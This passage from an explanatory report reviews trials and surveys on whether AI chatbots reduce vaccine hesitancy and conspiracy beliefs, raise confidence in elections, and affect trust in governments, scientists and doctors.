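GPT-4o also had little information to help it tailor its replies. The parents wrote about 63 words each in the whole conversation, and the reason GPT-4o received in advance came from a fixed list, whereas the conspiracy experiments used participants' own words. In one published conversation, a parent's main difficulty was that nobody had offered her daughter the vaccine. She thought this was done at school. GPT-4o helped by explaining whom to ask, but she hardly needed persuading.

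The amount of information may matter more than the format. GPT-4o wrote about 820 words per conversation in its usual style and 370 when it kept its replies short, while the official texts contained 589 to 680 words. That explanation fits the finding that facts account for most of the persuasive effect, but halving the length of the replies did not make them less persuasive in Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories.

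The trial also gave the leaflet better conditions than it usually gets. Parents could not move on from the text for three minutes, and 98% of those who answered said they had read it carefully. At home, many leaflets are thrown away unread. A leaflet also depends on the publishing agency's reputation, which could be a growing weakness now that official US vaccine advice is in dispute.

A conversation might also work much better than a brochure for a few people, even if the average effects are equal. In the larger American trial, GPT-4 Turbo was more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intention by over 30 points. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the trial, so it needs confirming. One possible explanation is that some parents have an unusual worry that no leaflet mentions.

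### More bookings without a change of mind

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China in which a chatbot did affect parents' behavior. The trial ran in 2024 in Shanghai and Anhui Province, with parents of middle-school girls, mostly aged 12 to 15. The researchers randomly assigned whole school classes, so that parents in 90 classes could use the chatbot for two weeks and parents in another 90 had only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew on a database of checked information from Chinese health authorities, including where to get the vaccine and how to book.

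| | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Vaccination booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3%, then 70.9% | 72.1%, then 68.1% |
| Highly confident in the vaccine, before and after | 61.4%, then 66.5% | 57.8%, then 60.3% |

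The main result, which combines the top two rows, is that 7.1% of parents with the chatbot had booked or obtained the vaccine, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings, which the parents reported themselves. There were only 18 vaccinations, which the researchers checked against official records.

The chatbot made no significant difference to willingness or confidence. Parents who had it scored 0.7 points higher on a ten-point test of knowledge about HPV and rumours about the vaccine. Nearly three-quarters of parents had been willing from the start, so the chatbot seems mainly to have prompted willing parents to act. Sehgal and colleagues, by contrast, found a change in what parents intended but detected no change in what they did.

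It is unclear how much the conversations themselves prompted parents to book or vaccinate. Coordinators sent parents in the chatbot group a link every four days, while the other parents received no such reminder. A text message with a booking address might have had some of the same effect. Parents who used the chatbot's friendly "nurse" character booked or vaccinated more often than those who used only its "expert" (9.6% against 5.2%), but parents chose the character themselves, so the difference could reflect who chose each one.

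Two trials in Hong Kong also found higher vaccination rates among people offered a chatbot. In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, about 68% of South Asian residents in the chatbot group had a flu vaccination within three months of the programme's end, compared with 2% of the control group. That 66-point gap is hard to attribute to persuasion alone. The paper cites another trial, among people aged 65 or older, in which the rates were 50.5% with the chatbot and 35.5% without it. Sehgal and colleagues caution that some successful vaccine chatbots, including one for pneumococcal vaccination, were rule-based or hybrid systems within a wider health service, which makes them a poor guide to the effect of a single chat with a language model.

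### Hesitancy and distrust

A hesitant parent may think health officials lie, or may only want to know about side effects. Most of these trials recruited people who had questions about vaccines rather than people who distrusted health officials. Among parents in the study by Sehgal and colleagues, "not believing in vaccinations" scored only 32 out of 100 as a reason for hesitancy, less than half the score for side effects.

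The same is probably true of a recent trial about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent*. It accepted American parents who rated their intention to vaccinate at 6 or lower on a scale from 1 to 7, which includes people who had almost decided to do so. In August and September 2025, the researchers assigned 180 of them to view slides about either MMR or car seats and then chat about the same subject. The MMR chat used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people work through their own mixed feelings. Intention ended about one point higher in the MMR group, and the difference was similar in a separate follow-up sample of 66. The control group got neither the MMR slides nor the MMR chat, so the slides alone might explain much of the difference. The trial did not measure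 whether any child got the vaccine.

Sehgal and colleagues asked parents at the start how much they trusted public health institutions, but did not include that trust among the 13 characteristics they checked for differences in the effects. The closest substitutes were political views and the parent's own COVID-19 vaccination status, and neither made a clear difference.

*Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* provides the most direct evidence on distrust. In this study, 743 vaccine sceptics either had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT or read a fact sheet that debunked myths. ChatGPT did better, reducing people's confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9%. But ChatGPT worked best on people who doubted that vaccines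 are effective, and had only a limited effect on those who mistrusted institutions. The effect on refusal had shrunk after a month, and neither method significantly changed broader scepticism about vaccines.

Someone who doubts that a vaccine works may lack a figure that a chatbot can supply, but someone who thinks the health agency lies has a reason to dismiss that figure, because it probably comes from the agency. Trust in institutions also predicted who changed their minds most in the 2024 conspiracy experiments.

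*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in a government as an outcome. The study recruited 177 adults in Hong Kong who had refused COVID-19 vaccines or had accepted them only because a government, school or employer required it. Most had received three doses. For five weeks, one group took online lessons and talked to a chatbot that followed structured motivational dialogues. The other group received links to government websites.

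Vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust in the government to give the best possible information about the vaccine rose from 41 to 56 out of 100 in the chatbot group and from 42 to 44 in the other group. The gap of 11.5 points was barely significant, and three months later it had shrunk to 2.4 points, which could have been chance. One of the lessons was about the government's efforts in the pandemic, so the chatbot itself may have contributed little to the rise in trust. Li and colleagues also removed the "30% top outliers" from their analysis, an unusually large share. They report that a second analysis supported their findings, but the study is weak evidence that a chatbot can restore trust.

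### Signs of backfire

None of these trials found that a chatbot made people less willing to vaccinate on average. But in Sehgal and colleagues' trial, parents' intention to vaccinate was lower after conversations in which GPT-4o focused on personal empathy, and higher after those in which it cited trusted experts or the protection of other people. GPT-4o may have shown more empathy to parents who were already reluctant, so the empathy may not have lowered their intention.

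People who left early are a bigger problem. In that trial, 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot (11%) started the session but never gave a final rating, compared with 20 of the 649 others (3%). Parents without a final rating had been slightly more hesitant at the start. If some left because the chatbot annoyed them, the results would not show that backfire. But some may have left because the software was slow, taking up to 30 seconds to reply. In the larger American trial, about as many people dropped out of the brochure group as the conversation group, and both groups lost more people than the one given an unrelated chat, so some people may not want to be told about vaccines in any format.

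The researchers had also instructed GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to argue for vaccination, so these conversations differed from one in which a parent asks an ordinary chatbot for the dangers of the HPV vaccine.

### From intention to vaccination

In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, neither GPT-4o nor the official text detectably increased vaccination. Across the four groups, 82 parents had reported by day 45 that their child had been vaccinated. The odds of a reported vaccination were 1.7 times as high with GPT-4o's usual style as with no message, but the plausible range was 0.9 to 3.3, so the trial could neither establish a useful effect nor rule one out.

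Some simple arithmetic shows how hard such an effect would be to detect. Suppose that parents' ratings are accurate, so that a gain of 3.7 points means 3.7 more vaccinated children per 100 over the year, spread evenly across the months. In a group of 324 parents, the number of extra vaccinations within 45 days would be:

324 × 0.037 × (45 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.5

The trial was too small to distinguish one or two extra vaccinations from chance, so its null result on vaccination would be unsurprising even if every parent had meant what they said.

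Many people who intend to vaccinate still won't, because they also have to book an appointment, find time and sometimes pay. The parents in Hou and colleagues' trial faced prices from about $48 to $183 a dose. The version most of them wanted often had a waiting list of half a year or more, which a chatbot can't shorten even if it tells parents where to sign up. Almost half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional, but only 7.1% went on to book or vaccinate.

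Other people see no urgent need for a vaccine. *Shifting Attitudes from Willingness to Uptake in COVID-19 and Influenza Vaccination* looked at people who had been hesitant about a COVID-19 vaccine and did not get one. About 66% said this was partly because they thought they were unlikely to be infected, while far fewer mentioned earlier side effects (14%) or tiredness with vaccines (12%). One of Li and colleagues' participants likewise said he might reconsider if the virus became more deadly. Correcting a myth would do little to persuade someone who accepts that the vaccine is safe but sees no need for it.

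Programmes that rely on human conversation face the same difficulty. *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention* covered 338,718 American veterans at ten health facilities. Patients at the facilities that trained staff in motivational interviewing were no more likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine than patients at the other facilities.

Sehgal and colleagues included one test of behaviour, offering the American parents a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy. Clicking it took almost no effort, yet very few parents did. Nobody clicked in the group that had read the official text, even though that text had raised intentions to vaccinate the most. Some parents may have planned to ask their own doctor instead.

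## Whether changed beliefs restore trust in government and science

A chatbot can weaken someone's belief in a conspiracy theory or make a parent slightly more willing to vaccinate a child, but neither change shows that the person trusts the government or scientists more. Few researchers have asked about trust directly. Those who asked about trust or something close to it mostly found that it changed less than belief did.

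### How a false claim can go while distrust stays

One corrected claim is only slight evidence of how an institution generally behaves. Suppose a woman remembers ten disputes involving a health agency and thinks the agency lied in eight of them. If a chatbot convinces her that the agency told the truth in one of those eight, she still counts seven lies and can reasonably go on distrusting the agency.

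A correction can also replace one reason for distrust with another. Someone who stops believing that officials planned a shooting may instead conclude that they were too incompetent to prevent it.

Researchers need to ask different questions to detect these differences. The examples below come from three papers: *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues); *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026); and *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment on political influencers.

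| What the question measures | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim | "There is a cover-up or conspiracy surrounding Trump's attempted assassination" | 0 to 100 |
| Trust in one official account | How much do you trust the official explanation of the attempt? | 1 to 10 |
| Confidence in a process | How confident are you that ballots throughout the US will be counted accurately? | 0 to 10 |
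| Trust in an institution | How much do you personally trust or distrust state and local election boards? | Five options from distrust to trust |

Only the last question is directly about an institution. Its middle answer, "neither distrust nor trust", separates people who distrust election boards from those with no view of them, which surveys of political trust usually don't do. The researchers who studied influencers asked about scientists and doctors in the same way.

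### Two shootings in the news

In July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and in September 2025 another killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university in Utah. Conspiracy theories about both shootings spread within days. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran an experiment within eleven days of each shooting to test whether a chatbot could weaken belief in these theories before much evidence existed.

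The researchers used Google's Gemini, whose training had not covered either shooting, so they gave it a summary of news reports. The summary separated confirmed facts, claims that investigators or journalists had already disproved, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. Gemini had no other information about the event in the Trump experiment, but in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web to verify facts. Even so, it told 34 people that Kirk had not been murdered, and denying a well-known murder could easily strengthen someone's suspicion of a cover-up.

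The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 with such views about the Kirk shooting. The researchers assigned about half of each sample to a debunking dialogue, which lasted seven minutes on average. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points, and the rest had an unrelated chat with Gemini. The table shows how the debunking group differed from each of the other two afterwards, in points on a 100-point scale.

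| | Trump: against unrelated chat | Trump: against fact sheet | Kirk: against unrelated chat | Kirk: against fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the person's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

*Could have been due to chance.

These falls in belief are smaller than those for older theories, such as theories about the moon landings, but still notable given how little information Gemini had. Trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting did not clearly change. The researchers suggest this was because officials had offered hardly any explanation to trust, beyond admitting that security had failed.

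That admission also makes it unclear whether trust should have risen. The summary the researchers gave Gemini listed a failure to secure a rooftop and poor coordination between the Secret Service and local police. A participant who stopped believing in a plot but still had a low opinion of the Secret Service would have understood the evidence correctly.

After the Kirk shooting, trust in the official explanation did rise compared with the unrelated chat. But the fact sheet seems to have produced more than half of this gain without any conversation, while it did little to weaken people's own theories:

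Gain in trust from the fact sheet: 5.1 − 2.2 = 2.9
Fall in belief from the fact sheet: 7.5 − 6.5 = 1.0

So talking to Gemini was clearly better than reading at changing beliefs, but not clearly better at raising trust. Even the 5.1 points concern trust in a single account. A person can accept what the police say about one murder because the evidence is good and still doubt the police in general.

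Gemini's methods may also have limited the effect on trust. Because there was little evidence about the Trump gunman, Gemini relied less on facts than models had in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources. One reply advised the participant to "cross-reference information with trusted sources", but someone who distrusts investigators and newspapers may have no such sources.

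More people also left during the debunking dialogues. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out, compared with three from the unrelated chat and none from the fact sheet. The researchers treated all of them as unchanged, which is a sensible assumption about belief, but the results would not show if some left because the conversation had made them more suspicious.

### What people believed about the next event

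Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities charged a second man with attempted assassination. The researchers asked 270 of the original believers about the new case. Those who had been through a debunking dialogue had about half the odds of expecting that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth, and about half the odds of expecting that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

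These answers come closer to institutional distrust than anything the researchers measured right after the conversations, because they show how people expect the powerful to behave next time. If the result is real, arguing about one plot made people less inclined to assume another. But the sample was small, and the researchers had not registered the Trump study in advance.

The researchers did register the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, which had 872 participants and was less encouraging. About a month after the dialogues, they asked about a mass shooting at a Michigan church, including whether people trusted the official explanation. On the combined score, the debunking group differed from the others by less than half a point, a difference that could be due to chance.

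The same people also rated general conspiracy statements, such as the claim that the government carries out terrorism on its own soil and disguises its involvement. The debunking group agreed with these statements 3.3 points less. After the researchers adjusted for differences in who had returned, the gap was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. One conversation might make people slightly less suspicious of governments in general, but the evidence is weak.

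### Fraud claims and confidence in elections

Voters can stop believing a specific claim of fraud, such as that dead people voted in Arizona, and still distrust elections. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Carey and colleagues successfully debunked particular claims about the 2022 race for governor of Arizona, but voters' general confidence in elections did not rise.

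Three newer experiments used AI in different ways shortly before the 2024 presidential election. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, a model argued with Republicans about the fraud claims they had described. Linegar and colleagues tried prebunking, or refuting a rumour before people meet it. Registered voters talked to a GPT-4o chatbot or read an article it had written, then read real news articles that repeated the rumours. Stagnaro and colleagues paid conservative Republicans to study about 24 short lessons on election security and fraud claims from both parties, with an AI tutor to answer questions.

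The table converts the immediate results to a 100-point scale. Each figure is a difference from a group that received unrelated or neutral material.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in fraud | Wider confidence in elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dialogues on Democracy*, second experiment | 598 | −3.6 | No clear change |
| Linegar and colleagues | 5,432 | −3.2 | +1.6 |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 871 | −10.9 | +9.6 |

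The dialogues were the closest to a conversation with an ordinary chatbot. They reduced Republicans' belief that fraud had changed the 2020 result, but only from about 80 to 76 out of 100. Participants were no more likely to expect a fair count in 2024, which is unsurprising because most of them still thought the previous election had been stolen. The dialogues also did not change how likely people said they were to vote, though nearly all had planned to vote from the start.

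In Linegar and colleagues' experiment, people became more confident in the national vote count, but not clearly more confident that their own ballots or those in their county were counted correctly. The researchers think this is because the rumours were about large-scale fraud. Refuting them seems to have corrected a specific worry rather than created general faith in elections. The effect may have been diluted, because 31% of the people assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. Among those who used the material properly, belief in the rumours fell further, but confidence in the national count rose by almost the same amount as in the whole group.

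About a week later, after Trump had won the election, belief in the rumours was still lower, but the gain in confidence was too small to detect. Republicans' confidence had risen by about one point out of ten relative to Democrats', roughly six times the 0.16 points that prebunking had added. Political scientists call this the winner effect. It suggests that people judge an institution largely by whether it gives them the result they wanted, and a chatbot cannot change that result. In medicine, a patient's next appointment may likewise affect her trust in a hospital more than anything a chatbot tells her about it.

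Stagnaro and colleagues' lessons raised confidence much more, by about as much as they reduced belief in fraud. Confidence in the coming 2024 election also rose by 8.5 points, although the lessons didn't cover it. General confidence rose by 14.7 points among participants who had started below the middle of the scale. This is the best evidence that facts can change a broad judgement and not just belief in a single claim.

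But it took a long course, and participants earned more for doing well on the quizzes. The AI tutor was only an optional aid, so the experiment shows the effect of a large amount of information rather than of a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that a long study may have attracted people who were unusually open to new information. Two weeks later, the gain in general confidence was 3.6 points. That may be an underestimate, since the researchers assumed that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view.

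None of these results concerns trust in the officials who run elections. Confidence in the count is related, but a voter may think the machines are secure and still think the county clerk is biased. Linegar and colleagues asked about confidence in government only as a secondary measure, and their main findings do not cover it.

Election officials interviewed for *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button* (2026) described trust as slow to rebuild, and their hard work to restore it often had little effect. One credited their office's relationships in the community with keeping a situation from getting "out of control". A chatbot can supply the facts about a voting machine, but it doesn't have a neighbour's long-standing relationship with the voter.

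### Climate scepticism and trust in scientists

Climate change is harder for most people to judge for themselves, because only specialists can check the measurements and models behind it. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind* describes research in which people discussed politically charged false beliefs with ChatGPT, and 29% switched to a more accurate position. Certainty fell for every false belief popular among Democrats, and for all those popular among Republicans except the ones about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

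Distrust of scientists and party loyalty could explain both exceptions equally well. Distrust is plausible because ChatGPT also had only a limited effect on vaccine sceptics who mistrusted institutions. We can't tell whether anyone's trust in scientists changed, because the reported outcome was how certain people were about a claim.

*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites 2025 studies in which other researchers used AI conversations to address climate scepticism, inaction and sceptics' engagement with climate science. Success on any of these would not show whether people trusted science more. Someone might accept that burning coal warms the planet and still believe that scientists exaggerate the danger to win grants. They might also start reading climate research because they distrust it. To measure changes in trust, researchers would have to ask people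 about scientists as well as about the climate.

### Trust in government and trust in DeepSeek

People's trust in a government might also extend to a chatbot. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. Respondents rated their confidence in the competence and reliability of ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and their emotional trust in each, such as their willingness to share their feelings with it. They also rated statements about the government and the Communist Party, for example that the officials dealing with AI are trustworthy.

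The table shows estimated ratings, from 1 to 5, for people whose trust in government was one standard deviation below or above average.

| Trust in government | Competence: DeepSeek | Competence: ChatGPT | Emotional trust: DeepSeek | Emotional trust: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Higher | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with more trust in government clearly preferred DeepSeek, especially on emotional trust, where it led by 0.43 points. Among people with less trust in government, the two chatbots scored almost the same. We would expect this if people extend their trust in the government to a product that operates under its rules.

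The survey cannot show that trust in government caused the preference, because patriotism could produce both. Most respondents were young. People in mainland China generally need special software to reach ChatGPT, so those who use it may already be unusually favourable to it. Some respondents may not have answered questions about the Party frankly, even anonymously.

The "lower" group is also less distrustful than it sounds. Average trust in government was 3.67 and the standard deviation was 0.77, so one standard deviation below the average is:

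3.67 − 0.77 = 2.90

That is almost the middle of the scale. The survey compares people who trust the government with people who are lukewarm about it, and provides little evidence about those who think the government lies.

### An independent adviser or one more institution

Huang and colleagues expected people with little trust in government to be drawn to ChatGPT because it seems independent of the Chinese state. Their figures give this little support. The less trusting group did not clearly prefer ChatGPT, and rated it lower on both kinds of trust than the more trusting group did. They seem to have seen it as another organisation to be wary of rather than as an alternative to the state.

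Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statements a questionnaire contains, which would raise their scores for the government, DeepSeek and ChatGPT alike. This could explain why people who trusted the government also gave ChatGPT higher ratings, but it would not easily explain why DeepSeek's lead was larger among them.

The American experiments suggest that a chatbot does not need to seem independent to change a belief. Tech Policy Press reports that ChatGPT's persuasiveness did not depend on special credibility as a source. Boissin and colleagues found that people changed their minds about as much when they thought they were talking to an expert. But in Costello and colleagues' 2024 debunking experiments, people with less trust in institutions changed their minds less. Distrustful people may therefore resist a chatbot somewhat, even if they have nothing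 against chatbots in particular.

They may resist a chatbot more once they ask where its facts come from. Linegar and colleagues' chatbot got much of its information about election security from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the US government. Gemini's summary of the shootings came from major news organisations. A user who asks for sources will soon find institutions he distrusts among them, and might then begin to distrust the chatbot too. Or he might check a few of the agency's facts, find that they are right and think slightly better of it.

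People may also credit the chatbot, rather than government or science, for their more accurate beliefs. In the experiments with chatbots told to promote or debunk conspiracy theories, people trusted AI more after either kind of conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* raises the related concern that people may come to rely on the chatbot instead of learning to judge claims for themselves. A user could then hold more accurate beliefs about vaccines, distrust the health agency as much as before, and ask the chatbot instead of the agency when the next outbreak begins. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the chatbot's answer is.

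### What the missing measurements leave open

Li and colleagues' vaccine study in Hong Kong is one of the few chatbot experiments that measured trust in a government before and after. The gain in trust over the comparison group mostly faded. The Kirk experiment ended with some questions about institutions, but the researchers treated them as unrelated to the study.

Without such questions, people whose beliefs changed for very different reasons look the same. Suppose two participants in the Kirk experiment each lower their belief in a cover-up by seven points. One now thinks the FBI is honest. The other still thinks the FBI lies whenever it can, but finds the evidence in this case too strong to deny. They will probably respond quite differently to the FBI's next statement. The results for the church shooting suggest that the second kind of change may be common, though a mixture of both could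 have produced them.

The same gap makes people's behavior hard to predict. A patient who learns that her drug is safe may take it without trusting the hospital. She may also refuse the next drug, because the chatbot answered her objection to the first one but did not change her opinion of the hospital. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask about the drug and the hospital separately, then follow up when the hospital recommends something new.

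## What surveys and real conversations show about ordinary use

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the subject and told the chatbot which side to take. Surveys and records of real conversations show what happens when users choose their own questions and the chatbot follows only its developer's instructions. But people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so any difference between users and non-users may have existed beforehand.

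### Vaccine myths among people who use AI for health

In May 2026 KFF asked 2,480 American adults about four false claims about vaccines. One was that the MMR vaccine, for measles, mumps and rubella, is a proven cause of autism. Overall, 26% thought this was true, though only 4% were certain. The table shows how the answers varied with people's sources of health information.

| Group | Share of all adults | Say the MMR claim is definitely or probably true |
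|---|---|---|
| Use AI for health at least weekly | 20% | 35% |
| Never use AI for health | 41% | 20% |
| Use social media for health at least weekly | 26% | 37% |
| Never use social media for health | 39% | 16% |
| Have no health care provider they trust | 16% | 39% |
| Have a provider they trust | 84% | 24% |

The 20% in the second row is for people who never use AI for health, not for everyone who uses it less than weekly. KFF gives no figure for the 40% of adults who use it monthly or occasionally, but the other numbers imply one:

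(26 − 0.20 × 35 − 0.41 × 20) ÷ 0.40 = 27

Belief seems to rise steadily with use, from 20% to about 27% to 35%. Chatbots may be spreading the myth, or people who already believed it may use chatbots more.

Weekly AI users were also more likely than those who never use AI for health to believe that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles and that mRNA vaccines alter DNA. KFF reports no such difference for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. Of the four claims, this one is probably the most closely related to distrust of institutions, because it implies an enormous cover-up. People without a trusted provider were more likely than others to believe it (46% compared with 24%).

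The link between AI use and these beliefs remained statistically significant after KFF adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026) also lists insurance status among the adjustments. Such an adjustment compares users with non-users who are similar in age, education and so on. It can't remove differences in characteristics it leaves out, and the lists for AI use include neither trust in doctors nor use of social media. People who use both AI and social media every week appear in two rows of the table, so social media use may explain some of the gap for AI. KFF also doesn't say how large the gap was after the adjustment.

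Changes over time offer a rough check on whether AI use causes the differences in belief. According to KFF, weekly use of AI for health rose from 13% of adults in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026, and the share who never used it fell from 63% to 41%. If AI use caused all of the differences, this growth should have raised belief in the MMR myth by between two and three points nationally. Belief was 24% in January 2025 and 26% in May 2026, but the margin of error was three points, too large to tell a rise of that size from no rise. Belief that mRNA vaccines alter DNA fell from 30% to 24% in the year to May 2026, so if chatbots were spreading that myth, other influences more than offset their effect.

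### Why people ask a chatbot about their health

The most common reason for asking a chatbot about health is to get a quick answer, but other reasons are more relevant to distrust. In KFF's poll of 1,343 adults in early 2026, 36% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 18% said a major reason was that the information seemed as reliable as what a provider would tell them. The second reason does not necessarily mean they distrust doctors, since someone can think highly of both.

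Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 21% said they had done so because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. Scott Winters, in his lawsuit, also describes turning to AI after a provider made him feel dismissed. Gallup does not report how many non-users had felt dismissed, so we can't tell whether people who have felt dismissed are more likely than others to use AI.

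Most people do not seem to be replacing their doctors with AI. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users had researched a question with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so after a visit, while 46% said AI had made them more confident when talking to a provider. Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, report that about eight in ten adults had asked a health professional for information in the past year, compared with three in ten who had asked AI. There is little direct evidence that distrust drives people to chatbots. *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* found that people with less trust in the health system used AI for health somewhat more, but the difference could have been due to chance.

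Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of what AI told them. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asks about a provider "you otherwise would have seen". This is the right comparison for judging whether AI changed someone's behaviour, but it relies on people knowing what they would have done without AI.

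The question also combines treatment refusal with care avoidance, because it covers both visits a doctor had recommended and visits people were only considering. Some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary. An assistant principal in Alabama told Swenson and Sanders that she uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or monitor a minor ailment. She saves a morning if the advice is right, but she may not find out until much later if it is wrong, as Winters says happened to him. Gallup did not ask whether the people who skipped a visit distrusted doctors.

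### How selection alone could produce the gap

A gap like KFF's could appear even if no chatbot ever changed anyone's mind about vaccines. Suppose, as an invented example, that 230 of 1,000 adults believe the MMR myth before any of them uses AI. Later, 30% of the believers start using AI for health every week, compared with 17% of everyone else.

| | Use AI weekly | Do not use AI weekly | Total |
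|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the myth | 69 | 161 | 230 |
| Do not believe it | 131 | 639 | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Share who believe it | 35% | 20% | 23% |

A poll taken afterwards would find that 35% of weekly users and 20% of all other people believed the myth. The example is simpler than KFF's poll because it puts all other people in one group, but the selection effect works the same way.

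The same table could have come about differently. Perhaps 59 of the 200 users believed the myth at first and chatbots persuaded ten more, or perhaps 79 believed it and chatbots talked ten of them out of it. In all three cases, the poll would find 69 believers among the users. A single survey therefore can't show whether chatbots spread the myth, reduced belief in it or had no effect.

Selection still needs a cause, and having no trusted provider cannot be the only one. Belief in the MMR myth is 15 points higher among people without a trusted provider, which happens to be the size of the gap for AI. Suppose that half of weekly AI users had no trusted provider and that everyone who never used AI for health had one. That is a far bigger difference than is likely, but it would produce only half of the gap:

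0.5 × (39 − 24) = 7.5 points

The rest would have to come from other differences, such as social media use, health worries or an existing interest in alternative medicine. Education is a less likely explanation because, according to KFF, about three in ten people at every level of education use AI for health at least monthly, whereas social media use is more common among people with less education.

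Selection probably explains much of the gap, because mainstream chatbots seem to defend vaccines more often than they attack them. Natural News complained that both Grok and Gemini defended vaccines. The chatbots in the vaccine trials did not make parents less willing to vaccinate on average, although researchers had told those chatbots to recommend vaccination. A user who asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism might get a more one-sided answer than those parents did. To separate selection from the effect of the chatbots, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after they began using AI.

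### Trust in doctors among Chinese patients who use AI

A Chinese study of people who both use AI and see doctors had more hopeful results. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 adults who had asked AI about symptoms, then surveyed 546 people online. Most interviewees said AI had strengthened their trust in doctors or left it unchanged.

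They described two ways in which AI could strengthen trust. First, it could agree with the doctor. One patient with stomach pain feared a virus that was in the news, but AI and the doctor both suggested that diet was the more likely cause. The patient accepted the diagnosis and trusted the doctor more. Second, AI could explain the doctor's decisions. Some patients had suspected their doctors of prescribing unnecessary treatment until AI explained the reasons for it. This matters for institutional distrust because a rushed doctor who gives no reasons can easily look dishonest.

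Some reluctant patients also went to hospital because of AI's advice. One had assumed a problem would go away until AI advised prompt treatment. Winters alleges that ChatGPT did the opposite.

In another case, AI suggested that a woman's pain might be shingles, but a doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and nothing was wrong with her breast. She trusted the first doctor less afterwards but kept seeking medical care. The first doctor's caution may have been reasonable, so it is hard to say whether her loss of trust was warranted.

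Many interviewees hid their use of AI because they feared the doctor would take it as a sign of distrust. Doctors can't correct what AI told a patient if they don't know about it. The interviewees who did mention using AI usually found that the doctor responded well and explained more.

The survey found that people who thought more highly of AI's help with self-diagnosis also trusted doctors more. A difference of one point in their rating of AI, on a five-point scale, went with a difference of about half a point in trust:

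0.10 (AI agreed with the doctor) + 0.13 (AI explained the doctor's reasoning) + 0.25 (neither) = 0.48

The survey did not test whether using AI increases trust in doctors, because everyone in it had used AI for self-diagnosis and seen a health professional in the previous six months, so there were no non-users for comparison. It shows that the two opinions were correlated among AI users. Either one may have influenced the other, or some people may give high ratings to everything. All six main measures rose and fell together, which fits the last explanation. Ding and Wang did not adjust for age, education or health, and the AI conversation and the doctor's visit could have been about different illnesses.

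The survey also missed people who had asked AI and then stayed away from doctors. Anyone in Winters's position during his weeks in the recliner might not have qualified. The interviews are better evidence of how AI can support trust, but they cannot show how often it does.

### When an AI contradicts the doctor

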